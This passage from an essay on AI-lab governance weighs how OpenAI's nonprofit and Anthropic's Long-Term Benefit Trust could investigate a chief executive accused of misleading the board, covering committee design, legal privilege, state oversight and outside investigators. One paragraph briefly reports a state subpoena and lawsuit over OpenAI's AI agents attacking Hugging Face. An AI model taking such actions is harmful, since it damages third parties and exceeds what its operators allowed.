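OpenAI Group's board supervises the executive and can order staff to cooperate. But all its members who also sit on the Foundation's board would be witnesses in both roles. Some also have business ties. The *Report Card* notes that Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo both own equity in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and that Taylor runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner. A board would need to ask how Altman and D'Angelo each came to invest in Cerebras, though owning the same stock doesn't make one man depend on the other in the way Rajaram arguably depended on Andreessen's firm at Coinbase.

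The Safety and Security Committee could examine a false statement about a safety test, since it oversees safety practices. It would have a much weaker claim to investigate a false statement about revenue. Any committee member other than Kolter and Christiano also sits on both boards.

The Foundation's board is the best place to start, because it can replace OpenAI Group's directors if they refuse to help. It could appoint Kolter, Christiano and a new director with no ties to either organization as a special committee. The new director should lead, because Kolter and Christiano both observe OpenAI Group's board meetings and may have heard the disputed statement. Christiano also worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, partly under Altman. That job ended years ago and probably wouldn't disqualify him, but the committee should disclose it.

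A Foundation committee can't dismiss OpenAI Group's chief executive, and under Delaware law only OpenAI Group's own directors can sit on a committee that exercises its board's powers. So OpenAI Group's board would need to pass a matching resolution that orders staff to cooperate and sets a date to vote on the findings. The chief executive should not vote on either resolution.

### Whose privilege would it be?

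If the Foundation hires the lawyers, the privilege belongs to the Foundation, and a later board of OpenAI Group can't waive it. But most of the witnesses would work for OpenAI Group. *Upjohn* protects what a client's employees tell the client's lawyers, and a court might decide that these witnesses aren't the Foundation's employees. The two organizations can reduce that risk by agreeing in writing, before the first interview, that they share a legal interest in the inquiry and will keep it confidential.

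Hiring one law firm for both the Foundation and OpenAI Group would be simpler, but it could cause problems if they later sued each other. In *In re Teleglobe Communications* (2007), a federal appeals court explained that when the same lawyers jointly represent a parent company and its subsidiary, neither can use the privilege against the other in litigation between them. If the Foundation decided to remove the chief executive and OpenAI Group fought the decision in court, each could read the other's communications with the shared lawyers.

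The Foundation should also keep OpenAI's in-house lawyers out of any investigation. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, part of the business, signed the 2025 memorandum on the nonprofit's behalf. This suggests that one legal department has served both organizations. Both boards must also openly form their committees before taking much legal advice about the chief executive. Otherwise, as a director of both organizations, he may be entitled to read that advice.

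### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no nonprofit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that stock generally lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board. After the listing, a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including electing the remaining directors.

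| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Directors it chooses | All of OpenAI Group's | A majority of Anthropic's |
| Information | The safety committee's chair receives board papers and attends meetings | Trustees can request what is reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose |
| Power to open an inquiry | Yes, into matters affecting the Foundation; cooperation from OpenAI Group needs a resolution or a contract | None known; trustees can ask directors to open one |
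| Who can sue over its failures | Attorneys general and possibly its directors | Anthropic and some large, long-standing shareholders |

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes the trustees' right to information. The right is broad, but Anthropic can withhold information for certain purposes, such as protecting customers' confidences or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. Trustees also have to know what to ask for. Kolter receives his papers without asking, but they may omit the important fact, while an Anthropic trustee who hears a rumor can request the laboratory's letter itself.

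If someone accused Anthropic's chief executive of misleading the board, the trustees probably couldn't run the inquiry themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They could urge the directors they chose to form a special committee, and could replace any who refused, but directors owe their duties to Anthropic and needn't take the trustees' instructions. A majority of the board could then dismiss the chief executive, though the founders' votes could keep him on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), notes that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant in October 2026. The trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, short of a majority.

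The trustees' position is also less secure than it looks. Morley and colleagues wrote that a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Trustees who pursued allegations against a popular founder might therefore face opposition like OpenAI's open letter, but from people who could also vote to overrule them.

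Anthropic's trust seems to fall outside charity supervision, because the Delaware statute its designers cite covers noncharitable purpose trusts. Anthropic does have shareholders, so if its board investigated a chief executive badly, a shareholder could bring a derivative suit and a judge might eventually apply the Zapata test. In that respect, Anthropic is easier to check than the OpenAI Foundation. A committee at Anthropic should probably not hire Wilson Sonsini, which advised Coinbase's committee, because two of the firm's partners helped design the trust and the firm is listed as counsel on the share offering.

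### A standing committee of nonprofit-only directors

The nonprofit could improve on these arrangements by keeping a permanent committee, with its own budget and lawyers, made up of directors who don't sit on the business's board. The members would already be in place when an allegation arrived, so nobody could choose them to suit the case. They wouldn't have voted on the business's decisions, and employees would know in advance whom to approach.

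A committee of two is too small, though, because doubts about one member can discredit the whole committee, as at Coinbase. The overlapping directors would also choose the committee's members and could decline to reappoint them. Part-time directors with no role in the business may not understand it well enough to notice what is missing from a briefing.

Some scholars raise a broader objection in a paper described by Fortune (2026). They warn of a "Ben & Jerry's risk", that the guardians of a company's mission will harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they intended. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. The warning has less force against a committee that can only find facts. Such a committee couldn't stop a product or block a sale, and the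 full boards would still decide whether to dismiss anyone. It could still waste a year investigating a grudge, so its charter should require a specific allegation before it opens an inquiry. With three or more members and fixed terms, the committee seems well worth having.

### A duty to give the attorney general the findings

Attorneys general can sue over a charity's bad investigation only if they know about it. OpenAI's memorandum makes directors on one of the Foundation's committees available to meet with California twice a year and senior managers every quarter, but it doesn't require them to mention an inquiry into the chief executive. A duty to hand over the findings would fix this. It would also encourage investigators to be thorough, because someone with the power to question their witnesses again would read the findings.

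Demanding documents afterward is slower. California subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 over its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. In November the state sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has tested those allegations.

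The lawsuit is also the best argument against the duty, because OpenAI would be giving its lawyers' findings to an opponent in court and would probably lose legal protection for them. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson had lost protection for an investigation report by giving it to the SEC and federal prosecutors, even though they had agreed to keep it confidential. If a statute compelled the disclosure, a company could argue that it had not waived protection, but a promise in a memorandum is voluntary. Lawyers who expect the state to read their report may also put less in it. Attorneys general in both states are elected, so an executive might reasonably fear that an unproven allegation would be raised in a campaign.

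A narrower duty would keep most of the benefit. It could require the nonprofit to notify the attorney general within ten days of opening an inquiry into a senior executive, naming the investigators and their ties. When the inquiry ended, the nonprofit would send a list of the allegations with a finding on each, along with the relevant unprivileged documents that predate the inquiry. The attorney general could then decide whether to ask for more.

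### An outside investigator named in advance

A board could also choose its investigator before any allegation is made, when an executive would have little chance to influence the choice. The nonprofit would sign a contract with a law firm or a retired judge, check for conflicts of interest every year, and agree on fees, powers and the form of the report. When an allegation arrived, the investigator could copy the chief executive's mailbox the same day.

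The arrangement can also create the ties it is supposed to avoid. A firm that has collected a retainer for six years may want to keep it. Its other partners may take on the company's investors or suppliers as clients, as happened during the Coinbase inquiry. Nobody can predict what expertise will be needed, since one case may depend on deleted messages and another on how to evaluate a model. The nonprofit could name two candidate firms, limit each to a single term of about four years, and bar them from other work for the company, its executives and their funds. It should pay them from its own money so that the business's finance department can't delay payment.

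The contract also has to state who can start an investigation. If that takes a vote of the full board, the chief executive's allies can block it. A better rule would let any two directors, or any one director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, start a preliminary review of up to 30 days. The investigator would preserve the records, interview the person who complained, and report to the independent directors on whether the allegation deserves a full inquiry. Some reviews would clear the executive after as much as a month under suspicion. That harm is probably tolerable if the review stays confidential and consists mostly of reading email.
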